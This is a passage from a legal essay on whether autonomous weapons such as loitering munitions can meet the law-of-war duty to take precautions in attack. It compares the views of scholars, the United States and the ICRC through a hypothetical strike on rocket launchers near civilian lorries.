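The comparison with government is also open to doubt. Lieblich accepts that the law of armed conflict does not refer directly to administrative law, and the short phrase "constant care" gives the comparison little textual support. The comparison also fits the war between Russia and Ukraine rather poorly, since both are states with large armies and increasingly autonomous weapons. Lieblich answers that attackers owe some discretion even to enemy soldiers. They may not strike soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so somebody has to notice when soldiers have done so or are that badly hurt.

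Lieblich limits this argument to weapons that lack human-like metacognition, so better software could in principle answer it. A weapon that recognised when its instructions had stopped making sense would at least cast doubt on the third step. Whether it was exercising discretion in Lieblich's sense would remain a philosophical question that accuracy tests could not settle.

### Who plans or decides

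Richard Moyes offered a simpler argument at the same UN meeting, in a paper for Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty's provision on weapons reviews. Moyes points out that "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in Article 57, are people, and that machines do not apply law. A weapon set to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles carries out a process, which the commander takes into account when judging whether the attack is lawful. Moyes adds that this argument does not depend on what future weapons can do.

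Some lawyers extend the point to international law as a whole. They argue that states act only through people, so only people can apply the law on a state's behalf. They infer that people must understand how a weapon will perform in the particular circumstances, set legal limits on its use, and revisit those limits if circumstances change materially after launch.

A related argument is that only a person can respect a rule, because a machine merely conforms to it. A speed limiter can keep a lorry below the limit, for example, but only the driver can obey the law. On this view, a commander can delegate scanning a road to a machine but cannot delegate respect for the rule.

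It is hard to deny that people owe the duty, and governments have nearly agreed that they do. A June 2026 draft from the UN expert group, quoted by Sari, calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". But this does not establish when the commander must have finished carrying it out. Those who think a commander can finish before launch read Article 57 as not specifying who or what performs each task. A commander might also respect the rule by choosing a reliable weapon and setting it carefully, just as a driver might respect a speed limit by fitting a limiter.

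How far this view rules out autonomous weapons depends largely on what counts as one attack. Moyes argues that people must judge every attack, so a machine may not go from one to the next on its own. He accepts that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects. If an hour's search for one battery over one stretch of farmland is a single attack, the commander has judged it. But Moyes also says that people must assess the specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. If that objective is the individual launcher by the bridge, nobody has assessed it, and almost every autonomous weapon would fail this requirement.

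Moyes does not go that far, and he denies that existing law straightforwardly implies a very narrow limit on these weapons. He worries mainly that militaries will define an attack so broadly that one approval covers a large operation. He argues that control weakens as the search area and search time grow, so a weapon that operates for longer may need some way for people to stop it. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for the study of humanitarian law, asks for more in a briefing on these weapons. It says that people must "adapt operations as required" and keep active control over every individual attack, either continuously or at frequent intervals. An hour-long search might meet that standard if an operator checked the weapon's feed every few minutes, but would fail it if the weapon had no data link.

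Having a person make the decision is also not enough. Moyes says that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no real control. This concern also applies to software that only advises people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to the group's research on automated tools, some of them based on AI, that Israel has used in Gaza. As at Kunduz, leaving the final decision to people guarantees little unless they have good information.

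### If machines obeyed the law better than people

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even assuming that they comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always choose to hold fire. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy soldier partly because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would remove such choices, and that armies that now use force selectively would attack every lawful target they could.

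Other writers base a similar objection on compassion. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges such objections by arguing that any assessment of human soldiers must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this difficulty by relying on the soldier's ability to choose. In their view, part of human dignity is being able to believe that one's fate is not sealed, even if a soldier spares someone on a whim.

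Some proponents of this view concede that their objection could be outweighed if the weapons greatly reduced harm, and that it would weaken if developers built weapons that sometimes held back when the law allowed force. Better software could therefore answer part of the objection. They also define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene at some point during the engagement, so a munition with a working abort link and an attentive operator would meet their standard.

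The argument is weak as an account of existing law, as Shany and Shereshevsky largely concede. They find it difficult to say that current law prohibits the weapons. They look for support in the Martens clause, a treaty passage more than a century old that appeals to humanity and the public conscience, and find more in human rights law. Article 57 also protects civilians, so it does not cover the man Orwell spared, who was a combatant.

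Their argument matters most in the lorry case if a strike near the lorries would be proportionate. A pilot who pitied the drivers might still refuse to attack, while the munition would go ahead. However, the commander keeps some of that choice by deciding whether to launch, and perhaps by setting the munition to hold fire near any other vehicle.

### Orders also bind people in advance

Armies often make decisions in advance. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as an exclusionary reason, which gives the recipient a reason to act without weighing the merits again. A gun crew ordered to fire at a set of coordinates does not reconsider whether the attack is wise, and military lawyers may have cleared the order beforehand. If no one has to exercise further discretion once an order is given, it is unclear why someone should have to once a weapon is programmed.

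Rules that restrict people's decisions can also protect civilians. General McChrystal's directive probably did so in Afghanistan, and the rules of engagement would have done so at Kunduz if troops had followed them.

Defenders of Lieblich and Benvenisti can answer that soldiers under orders still have some discretion. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and a crew must stop once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. Rules of engagement mostly permit troops to fire and seldom require it. Lieblich also places the duty on both commanders and subordinates, so it matters less that a gun crew cannot see the target if an observer can see it and call a halt. When a munition searches for a target without a data link, nobody in the chain of command can see the target and call off the attack.

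This answer works less well for long-range missiles. Lieblich says that bullets and shells differ from autonomous weapons because circumstances are highly unlikely to change before impact. But a cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes an hour and a quarter to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away, and militaries have long used missiles that they could not redirect in flight. A person has chosen the building to be hit, which helps with target verification, but a bus can still stop outside it while the missile is in the air. Either such missiles are unlawful too, or the law allows some gap between the last human decision and the strike. If it does, the dispute is about how long that gap may last and how much circumstances can change during it.

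### Weapons that states already accept

A person who had to approve every shot might be too slow to save a ship. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. The Phalanx gun can detect such a missile, assess the threat and fire without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it. An argument that implied all these states were breaking the law would be hard to accept.

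Lieblich's conclusion reserves final targeting decisions for people "when human lives are affected", so it would allow automatic guns to fire at incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard. This doesn't cover every case, since such guns can also fire at crewed aircraft, and their shells may hit something else. In 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at decoys that the battleship Missouri had released, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

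Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that people should act as a fail-safe, remain accountable and make the moral decisions, but that the amount of control should vary with the weapon and its use. A gun on a warship whose crew can switch it off might need less control than a munition over farmland. Anyone who accepts this view gives up the claim that no autonomous weapon can comply with the duty, and moves closer to the ICRC, which would strictly limit how militaries use these weapons.

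The Harpy is harder to exempt than the Phalanx, because people operate the radars that it destroys. Lieblich could accept that the Harpy is unlawful. He comes close to saying this of landmines, suggesting that they are perhaps indiscriminate because they too may strike long after anyone has made a decision. He thinks autonomous weapons are worse than mines in one respect. Commanders know that a mine is dumb and are likely to use it sparingly, but they may trust a sophisticated weapon to exercise the judgement that they have a duty to exercise themselves. His main support for this prediction is the well-documented tendency of people to rely too heavily on computers.

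## The view that commanders meet the duty when they choose and set the weapon

Lieblich fears that commanders will leave their judgement to the machine. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that commanders exercise that judgement when they decide to launch. They argue that Article 57 binds the people who plan an attack, who can meet its requirements in advance. In the lorry case, they would say the commander chose the means and methods by picking the munition and its settings, including how close a match it needs before it strikes. On this view, the commander complied with existing law if those choices were reasonable.

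### Deciding before launch

Much of this case comes from two lawyers who worked at the US Naval War College, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. In his 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt complained that its report *Losing Humanity* had left out the duty to take precautions, which he thought central to judging how anyone uses a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher developed the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They accept that software is unlikely for the foreseeable future to make the subjective judgements the law calls for, such as how many deaths would be excessive. But they argue that people can make those judgements earlier and turn them into numbers that the weapon applies.

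One example is how much doubt about a target a commander will accept. Software could score sensor data by how much each item raises or lowers the chance that the target is lawful. A rifle would raise the score, and a small body would lower it because it might be a child's. The weapon would not fire below a set score. A commander can reasonably accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet district, so Schmitt and Thurnher discuss thresholds that people could adjust before launch. They also imagine more advanced weapons that could take new settings in flight, such as after a report of displaced civilians nearby.

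Incidental harm is more difficult because the acceptable amount depends on the military advantage. Schmitt thinks a machine could usually estimate likely casualties as reliably as the methods military staff already use, but that valuing the advantage would be difficult for it. He suggests people set a maximum harm for each kind of target, such as a tank, and keep it very low because they cannot know the circumstances of the strike in advance. The software might then raise the limit in defined cases, for example if it detects a concentration of tanks or a tank heading for the front.

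Schmitt and Thurnher compare such limits to rules of engagement. When a strike would exceed one, the weapon breaks off or asks an operator for guidance. Applied to the lorry case, the approach looks like this:

| Duty | What the commander does before launch | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Loads the launcher's profile and sets how close a match the munition needs | A lorry matches the profile |
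| Choose means and methods that spare civilians | Picks a small warhead, keeps the search area off the road and limits the search to an hour | Drivers leave the road and cross the fields |
| Refuse an attack that would cause excessive harm | Estimates how many people might be near a launcher | Far more people are there |
| Cancel or suspend the attack | Sets conditions in which the munition holds its fire | Its sensors cannot detect those conditions |

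Schmitt and Thurnher place the "decisive juncture" at the order to send the weapon into battle. The commander must know its range and blast radius, and the values that other people have built into its software. A commander who cannot change those values has to decide whether the weapon will perform lawfully with them in this particular place. Anyone judging the decision later would ask how much of the scene the weapon could evaluate, how accurately it could do so, and how fast the scene was changing.

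Schmitt and Thurnher also say that launching generally becomes less reasonable as more time passes between the last human setting and the strike. Staff may base the settings on a study of how people in the area live and travel, and those habits change. Their argument therefore limits how long a weapon may search, though they give no number of minutes or hours. In a 2018 chapter on feasible precautions, Thurnher conceded that the duty raises valid concerns, but concluded that the use of these weapons will probably be lawful "under many circumstances". The more recent *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries develop and deploy them.

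Some of the people who set the weapon may be far from the battlefield and have finished their work years earlier. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, sees this as an advantage. Sassòli, who had seen many violations by people in real wars, thinks it more reasonable to expect compliance from someone building a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. A robot also has no survival instinct, so it can wait until somebody or something has established that the target is lawful.

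His support depends on states agreeing on what feasible precautions mean for such attacks and clarifying the accountability of those who produce and program the weapons. The weapon would also need constant updates on the military advantage, since destroying a launcher is worth less if the enemy is about to surrender. Read strictly, this last condition rules out a long search by a munition that nobody can contact.

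The legal scholar Tim McFarland, quoted in Jensen (2020), *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, defines a system as autonomous when it has an encoded representation of a goal and can act in its environment to further it. This definition fits the same view, because somebody has to encode the goal. A person's decision therefore still lies behind the strike on the launcher by the bridge, even if it was made long before the strike and far from it.

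### An analysis without a human analyst

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, goes further and argues that Article 57 prescribes a particular analysis but leaves open who or what performs it. On his reading, an attacker could rely on a machine if it could verify targets and weigh harm as well as people do. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible", not the "best application humanly possible".

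The obvious obstacle is Moyes's point that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people. Jensen's answer draws partly on the treaty negotiations. The Swiss delegation found the phrase ambiguous and feared it would make junior officers bear responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar worries. But a very large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat. Jensen infers that the duty applies at every level of command, and he extends it to the people who research, produce, review and approve a weapon.

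He supports this with an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target hidden by bad weather. A team that included a lawyer reviewed the target beforehand, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot neither gathers intelligence nor does any legal analysis. Armies routinely fight this way, so the law can hardly require each attacker to judge the target at the last moment.

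This is good evidence that several people can share the duty, but weak evidence that a machine can take it over, because the delegates were arguing about the ranks of officers and people reviewed Ekelhof's target. Jensen's list of responsible people is also too long, because an engineer who chose a matching threshold five years before the war did not plan an attack on this farmland. Schmitt and Thurnher's account handles the engineer better, since the commander adopts the threshold by launching a weapon that uses it.

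The two arguments depend on different technical capabilities. If the commander finishes the assessment before launch, the munition only has to behave predictably. Jensen would also let the weapon make the assessment itself just before it strikes, which requires far better software than a shape-matching munition has. He is in some ways the stricter of the two, because he says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information from outside or from its own sensors. He relies on rigorous weapons reviews to establish that it can. A munition that could neither receive a message nor detect the drivers would not meet this requirement.

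Yet Jensen also accepts that an attacker cannot recall a shell or some missiles once they are in the air. Whether the attacker must be able to stop a searching munition therefore depends on when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the munition is like the shell. If it begins when the munition picks out a vehicle, the attacker needs some means of stopping it during the search. It is unclear from his argument which applies to a weapon that searches for its target for an hour.

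### The position of the United States

The United States told the UN expert group in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the law of war is a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. It took the same position in a 2024 submission to the UN, and pointed to draft articles it had proposed with other states to clarify how existing rules apply. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a set of such articles, with Australia, Canada and Japan among the sponsors.

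The United States' working paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) sets out the legal reasoning for this view. It starts from the premise that the rules on attacks impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. Different people in the chain of command may carry out different parts of these duties. For example, a commander with authority over surveillance drones might decide whether sending one is feasible, while another unit delivers a warning.

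The hardest case in the paper is a weapon that strikes targets the commander did not know of when activating it, which describes the loitering munition. The United States argues that such a commander can comply in three ways at once:

- with distinction, by intending to attack only military objectives that may appear, and using a weapon that picks them out reliably;
- with proportionality, by judging that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive;
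- with precautions, by adding whatever else is feasible, such as warnings, monitoring, or a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself.

It compares this with anti-tank mines. A commander may lawfully mine a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set off a mine.

The comparison with minefields shows that an attacker need not always identify the individual target. But a minefield stays in place, so soldiers can mark and watch it, and even so, states have written special treaty rules for mines. The paper's other main example is a system that shoots down incoming rockets, and few civilian objects look like one. Neither example involves a weapon that searches roads for targets that look like ordinary traffic.

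The United States also says that activating a weapon may not in itself be an "attack". This makes sense for a defensive gun that stands ready all week and never fires. It causes a problem for the loitering munition, because if the attack starts only with the strike, the duty to take precautions in attack applies after the commander has finished making decisions. The paper's approach avoids this problem because the risk to civilians is still assessed at activation.

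The United States claims that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says that weapons that do what their operators intend help them to spare civilians. The 2019 paper adds that automatic logs could help investigators, that software updates could make a weapon better at avoiding civilians, and that a weapon could record where its own shells failed to explode. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) says autonomy can reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, presumably because a base that can shoot down incoming rockets has more time to check before it fires back. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said more generally in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

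Several of these benefits do not require the weapon to select its own target. One of the main examples in the 2019 paper is a semi-autonomous missile that recognises the air-defence system its operator has already chosen. Logs and software updates work just as well on a drone whose pilot approves every strike, and such a drone can also wait before firing because it has no crew aboard to protect. The case for autonomy after activation has to rest on narrower benefits, such as speed, endurance or working through jamming. The 2019 paper gives no casualty figures to show that these save civilian lives.

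### When the duty might require an autonomous weapon

If choosing an autonomous weapon is a choice of means, the rule on means could sometimes require it. Suppose a force has two ways to destroy the rocket launchers. Staff expect shelling the farmland to kill six civilians and the munition to kill one, and the two are equally likely to succeed. If using the munition brings no military disadvantage, the commander must use it.

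Schmitt and Thurnher state that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less incidental harm without lowering the chance of success or significantly endangering its operator. They call this rule on means the key to the whole controversy. The rule does not favour human control, so the same comparison can also require a commander to use an autonomous weapon. The United States comes closest to claiming such a duty in a cautious passage about a system that attacks enemy forces entering an area. Because this system might discriminate better than a minefield or artillery fire, its use "might even be regarded as an additional precaution that should be taken".

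Jensen finds further support in Article 57(3), on choosing the objective that endangers civilians least. Machines that can stay over an area longer could gather more information for that choice. This is a better argument for surveillance drones than for autonomous weapons, because a person could use the information to choose the objective. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, makes a stronger point. The law cannot strictly demand that soldiers die to protect civilians, but an army can expose a machine to destruction. A precaution that is too dangerous for a crew may therefore be feasible for a machine, although a remotely piloted aircraft could often take the same precaution.

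Any such duty would be narrow, applying to one attack at a time and only to weapons the force already has and can spare. Staff would also need evidence for their estimate of one death, ideally from tests on farmland with similar traffic. A separate dispute is whether a commander may choose a weapon that nobody can adjust after launch when an adjustable one is available.

Schmitt uses similar reasoning against a ban. Without autonomous weapons, he says, an army could lawfully use a crewed weapon that kills more civilians, provided the harm was still proportionate. That is true whenever the autonomous weapon would be safer. A ban's supporters can reply that commanders will also use autonomous weapons where they are not safer, and that comparing weapons for a single attack cannot show whether they would reduce civilian harm overall.

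### What the commander must have foreseen

The law judges an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack was proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive. In the lorry case, the commander did not have to predict that this column would arrive twenty minutes after launch. The commander met the duty by considering whether civilian vehicles might use the road, looking for evidence, and setting the weapon accordingly.

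According to Schmitt and Thurnher, a commander may not send an autonomous weapon on its own if other sensors would measurably improve identification and their use is feasible. For example, if a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the launchers are, the commander should use it. The commander need not do so if the enemy would probably shoot the drone down and it would add little information, or if using it elsewhere could save more civilians.

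The expected traffic matters because it changes how often a given setting leads to a mistake. Suppose the munition registers a match for 95 per cent of launchers and 2 per cent of civilian lorries. With four launchers and two lorries in the area, only about one match in a hundred would be a lorry. With the same munition and settings, but four launchers and forty lorries, it would be about one in six. A commander who expected an empty road could therefore reasonably choose a setting that would be hard to justify if the commander knew of a daily market there.

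A commander can foresee some changes without knowing when they will happen. Fighting drives people from their homes, and they leave by road. A commander attacking near a front line should allow for that, perhaps by keeping the search area well away from roads or cutting the search to fifteen minutes. But suppose the lorries came because a bridge 30 kilometres away had collapsed that morning and the police had sent traffic through the farmland. If nobody on the commander's side could reasonably have known, then on this view there was no breach, even if the munition killed every driver. A commander who did learn of the lorries could act on the duty to cancel or suspend the attack only if the munition had an abort link.

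### Changes that nobody thought of

A weapon's settings can provide only for changes that somebody anticipated. Staff who worried about lorries on the road may not have pictured villagers sheltering from shellfire under a launcher's camouflage net. A pilot who saw the villagers could recognise the problem without instructions covering that situation.

One answer is to give the munition a broad rule, such as holding fire if it detects any person or other vehicle within 100 metres of the launcher. The staff would not have to guess why people might be there. The rule would cover many unforeseen situations, but only those the sensors can detect, so it would not help with people hidden under a net. It also has a military disadvantage, because the enemy could easily, though illegally, protect every launcher by parking a civilian car beside it.

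The usual reply is that the law requires only what is feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that people also have to make quick decisions in confusing, unexpected events, and that the law does not require perfection from people or machines. The train on the Grdelica bridge surprised a human crew, and the review committee did not recommend a criminal investigation. This is a convincing answer to whether the commander is at fault, but it doesn't show that the villagers are as safe under the munition as they would be under a pilot.

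The reply also depends on when feasibility is judged. Nobody could call the munition back at the moment of the strike, partly because the commander had chosen one without a communications link. If feasibility were judged only at that moment, attackers could reduce their duties by buying weapons they cannot contact. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this problem because they judge the launch and would count the missing link as one of the risks the commander accepted.

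Fewer events are therefore unforeseeable than it first appears. An army can record how often civilians turn up unexpectedly, even if nobody may be able to predict why. If they entered the search area unexpectedly in ten of the last hundred missions, the next commander should assume a chance of about one in ten, whatever the cause. An army that keeps no such record will find it harder to defend its estimates as reasonable.

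The treaty's wording also poses a difficulty for this view. Jensen belonged to the group of experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. The group took the word "constant" in the duty of constant care to mean that those involved need situational awareness "at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". Jensen applies the duty to autonomous systems and would let the system itself exercise the care. But if duties bind only people, as the United States maintains, and the group's reading holds for a munition over farmland as well as for cyber operations, a person has to keep paying attention after launch.

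## The view that strict limits must replace later adjustment

The ICRC agrees with defenders of autonomous weapons that the commander has to assess the attack before launch. But it thinks a commander can do this properly only if very little is likely to change afterwards. It would therefore ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest so tightly that people would seldom need to adapt an attack.

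The ICRC published this argument in October 2025 and reissued it that December with a summary and minor edits. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short paper for governments, the ICRC denies that it wants to ban all autonomous weapons.

### Why every possible strike has to be lawful

The ICRC starts from the premise that only people can apply the law. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough for that purpose in the circumstances.

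Nobody needs to act after activation, so anyone who has to judge the strike must do so beforehand. The ICRC concludes from this that the attack begins at activation. It also regards each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages an object as a separate attack. On this view, a weapon that hits three launchers has carried out three attacks, all of which began when somebody activated it. Other lawyers place the start later, and Sari has criticised the ICRC's approach.

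Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examined the same question in a report for SIPRI. They thought activating an autonomous weapon was probably most like placing a mine, the act that one treaty regulates. But they suggested a possible exception for weapons activated elsewhere that start searching only once they reach their area. The munition in the lorry case could be one of these. If it took ten minutes to fly to its area, the exception would give staff ten more minutes to check the road, though this would help only if they could still contact the munition.

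Treating activation as the start of the attack has a practical benefit, because the rules on attacks then bind the commander while the commander can still decide not to launch. The American view that activation may not be an "attack" makes it less certain that the rules apply this early. The ICRC's inference is weaker for supervised weapons, since an operator watching a video feed can still make a legal assessment after activation.

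In the next and most demanding step, the commander must ensure before activation that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whatever triggers them, across the whole search area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander must allow for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable.

No commander could literally guarantee this for any weapon, since even ordinary shells sometimes land in the wrong place. The words "reasonably foreseeable" make the requirement workable, but the ICRC doesn't say how unlikely a mistake must be. If forty lorries are in the area and about one match in six is a lorry, the ICRC would presumably call the attack indiscriminate. If there are only two lorries and about one match in a hundred is a lorry, the ICRC's position is unclear.

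### How the limits follow

A commander can assess every possible strike only if there are few of them. Each of the ICRC's proposed limits rules some out.

| Proposed limit | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|
| Only military objectives by nature | The target stops being military before the strike |
| Short duration | Civilians arrive, or destroying the target no longer helps |
| Small area | Staff cannot check everything that might trigger a strike |
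| Few engagements | Mistakes add up, and later strikes may achieve less |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | The weapon hits a civilian object by mistake or harms bystanders |
| Supervision, with the ability to deactivate | Something happens that nobody planned for |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible | The weapon stays dangerous after it has served its purpose |

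The limit on targets deals with changes in their status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank's status does not change in this way, but destroying it must still offer a definite military advantage, which destroying an already wrecked tank would not.

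Limiting the duration of a search also limits the surrounding area that staff need to consider. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can reach the search area from up to 60 kilometres away during an hour's search, but only from up to 5 kilometres away during a five-minute one, which makes the surrounding area more than a hundred times smaller. At that speed, the lorries that arrived twenty minutes after launch were about 20 kilometres away when the munition took off, so images of the farmland would not have shown them.

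Neither the ICRC nor states have given a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the prevailing view among states is that the limit depends on the surroundings. The faster these change and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer to the strike the assessment has to be.

The limit on engagements partly concerns proportionality. A commander may judge several strikes together if they form one concerted attack, as when loitering munitions hit a series of radars to break an air-defence system. Otherwise the commander must weigh the expected harm of each strike against the advantage of that strike alone. If destroying the first two launchers ends the shelling, a third strike achieves much less for the same risk to drivers. The chance of a mistake also grows with each strike. If one match in six is a lorry, three strikes have roughly a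 two in five chance of hitting at least one lorry.

Keeping the weapons away from civilians is the strictest limit. A weapon used where there are no civilians or civilian objects cannot attack them by mistake or harm them while attacking something else. This limit would also make the others less important, except those that protect enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded.

Supervision follows from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC wants users to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off in time, "to the maximum extent feasible". If that is not feasible, it says the weapon must destroy or disable itself. The ICRC therefore accepts that militaries will sometimes use weapons that nobody can contact. In those cases, the other limits do have to replace later adjustment.

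### Why built-in safeguards are not enough

Engineers could give the munition a timer, a sensor that delays the explosion, or a rule to hold fire near other vehicles. The ICRC says such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

One reason is that the duty belongs to people, so someone has to judge whether a feature is adequate for the particular farmland on the morning of the attack. An engineer who designed the feature years earlier cannot make that judgment. The duty also continues during the attack, which is why the ICRC considers earlier instructions insufficient on their own.

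Time limits and hold-fire rules each cover only part of the danger. A timer set for an hour does not protect drivers who arrive after twenty minutes, and a hold-fire rule depends on the munition's sensors. Even if the munition has both features, staff still have to check recent images and consider issuing a warning. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse omitting a feasible precaution, including one that another weapon would have allowed.

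The ICRC and the United States disagree less than it may seem. The American working paper on implementing the law lists self-destruction among several possible precautions and does not claim that it is always enough. The ICRC also agrees that technical features matter when a commander chooses between autonomous weapons. It disagrees more sharply with people who, like Jensen, would let the weapon itself make the legal assessment.

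The ICRC's position that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient on their own is harder to reconcile with its fallback, which accepts a munition that nobody can contact as long as it destroys itself on time. The ICRC would probably answer that the law does not require people to intervene when it is not feasible. That answer would help the commander legally but do less for the drivers.

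### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, because a person's legal status can change in seconds and often depends on the meaning of a gesture. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to raise it. There is no agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a wish to surrender, whereas Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

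Civilians' status can be similarly hard to judge. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy may lose that protection during the theft, yet the two might look identical. The ICRC adds that using many autonomous weapons at once could kill all the soldiers who were trying to surrender or were already wounded, which may break the separate rule against denying quarter. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire autonomous weapons.

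These are good reasons for a ban in most battles, but they do not show that every use would be unlawful today. The ICRC says only that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations. Fencing off a strip of land and clearing it of civilians might reduce the risk to them, but it would not protect a soldier who tried to surrender there.

The proposed ban would not protect the rocket launchers simply because they have crews. It covers weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. A munition that searches for the shape of a launcher could still lawfully kill the launcher's crew. The ban by itself would not protect the lorry drivers either, because the munition searches for vehicles.

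### Weapons whose effects users cannot predict

The other proposed ban covers weapons whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. A commander who cannot tell what will trigger the weapon cannot direct it at a military objective, and the law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct.

Boulanin and colleagues similarly argued that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law demands, and trace them to whoever was responsible. A weapon whose effects people cannot foresee would most likely be unlawful.

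It is less clear which weapons would fail. The ICRC is most worried about software that keeps learning after activation, because the version that selects a target may differ from the one the commander tested. It also names swarms, whose combined behaviour users can predict only as a range of probabilities. But commanders already rely on probabilities when they estimate how far a bomb may miss. The important questions are whether tests in similar conditions have established those probabilities and whether they are low enough.

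Elsewhere the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, without distinguishing software that has stopped learning. That seems too broad, because engineers can train software to recognise launchers, freeze it and test it on thousands of images of lorries. They may be unable to explain every result, but they can measure how often the software is wrong on roads like this one. Those measurements would be unreliable if the enemy changed how its launchers looked or tried to deceive the sensors, and the ICRC says commanders must take such countermeasures into account.

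Governments also disagree on this question. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on government proposals and a workshop with 27 legal experts. They found wide agreement that unpredictable weapons make it harder to comply with the law, but disagreement over whether unpredictability can serve as a test for prohibiting a weapon. Several states said that a weapon's unpredictability often depends on where and how a military uses it.

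### The rocket launchers under the limits

The launchers pass the test for targets because they are military by nature, but the munition may still fail to distinguish them from the traffic. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over might instead hit trucks of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians.

The commander could shrink the search area to fields well away from the road, cut the search time from an hour to ten minutes and allow only one strike. The munition would then stop searching before the lorries arrived. With a video link, an operator could also stop the attack if a tractor appeared.

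The ICRC's limit concerning civilians determines whether the commander may launch at all. Recent images show empty roads, so perhaps no civilians are present. But a barn is a civilian object, and most farmland has one. Read literally, the limit would exclude nearly all inhabited countryside. A more practical reading would exclude only areas where something civilian is close enough to trigger a strike or be harmed by one, but the ICRC does not word the limit that way.

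The limits also have a military disadvantage. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cross an area three kilometres wide in under five minutes. Commanders want a searching munition largely because they do not know where such a target will be, but the limits work best when they do know. If the launchers escape and keep firing at a town, civilians there may be harmed because the limits protected the drivers. The commander would then need another way to stop the launchers, such as a drone whose pilot approves each strike.

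The legal standard for a target is also unsettled. An attack must be directed at a "specific military objective", and Bruun and colleagues found that some experts accept a class of targets, such as a type of launcher, while others insist on one particular target. The ICRC's reasoning does not require the commander to know in advance which launcher the munition will hit. Such a requirement would make the munition unlawful even over uninhabited desert.

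### Existing law or new law

The ICRC says its recommendations are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the limits. It also describes the recommendations as additional to existing rules, and in its August working paper it wrote of going "beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) where necessary.

The proposed limits partly restate existing law and partly go beyond it. The law already bans weapons that nobody can direct and requires attackers to consider foreseeable civilian harm before launch. The claim that a commander must assess every possible strike is a fairly persuasive interpretation of those rules. But some of the fixed limits would prohibit attacks that the law now allows. Proportionality permits some incidental harm, so present law does not confine attacks to places without civilians. The law also permits attacks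 on a requisitioned lorry while soldiers are using it.

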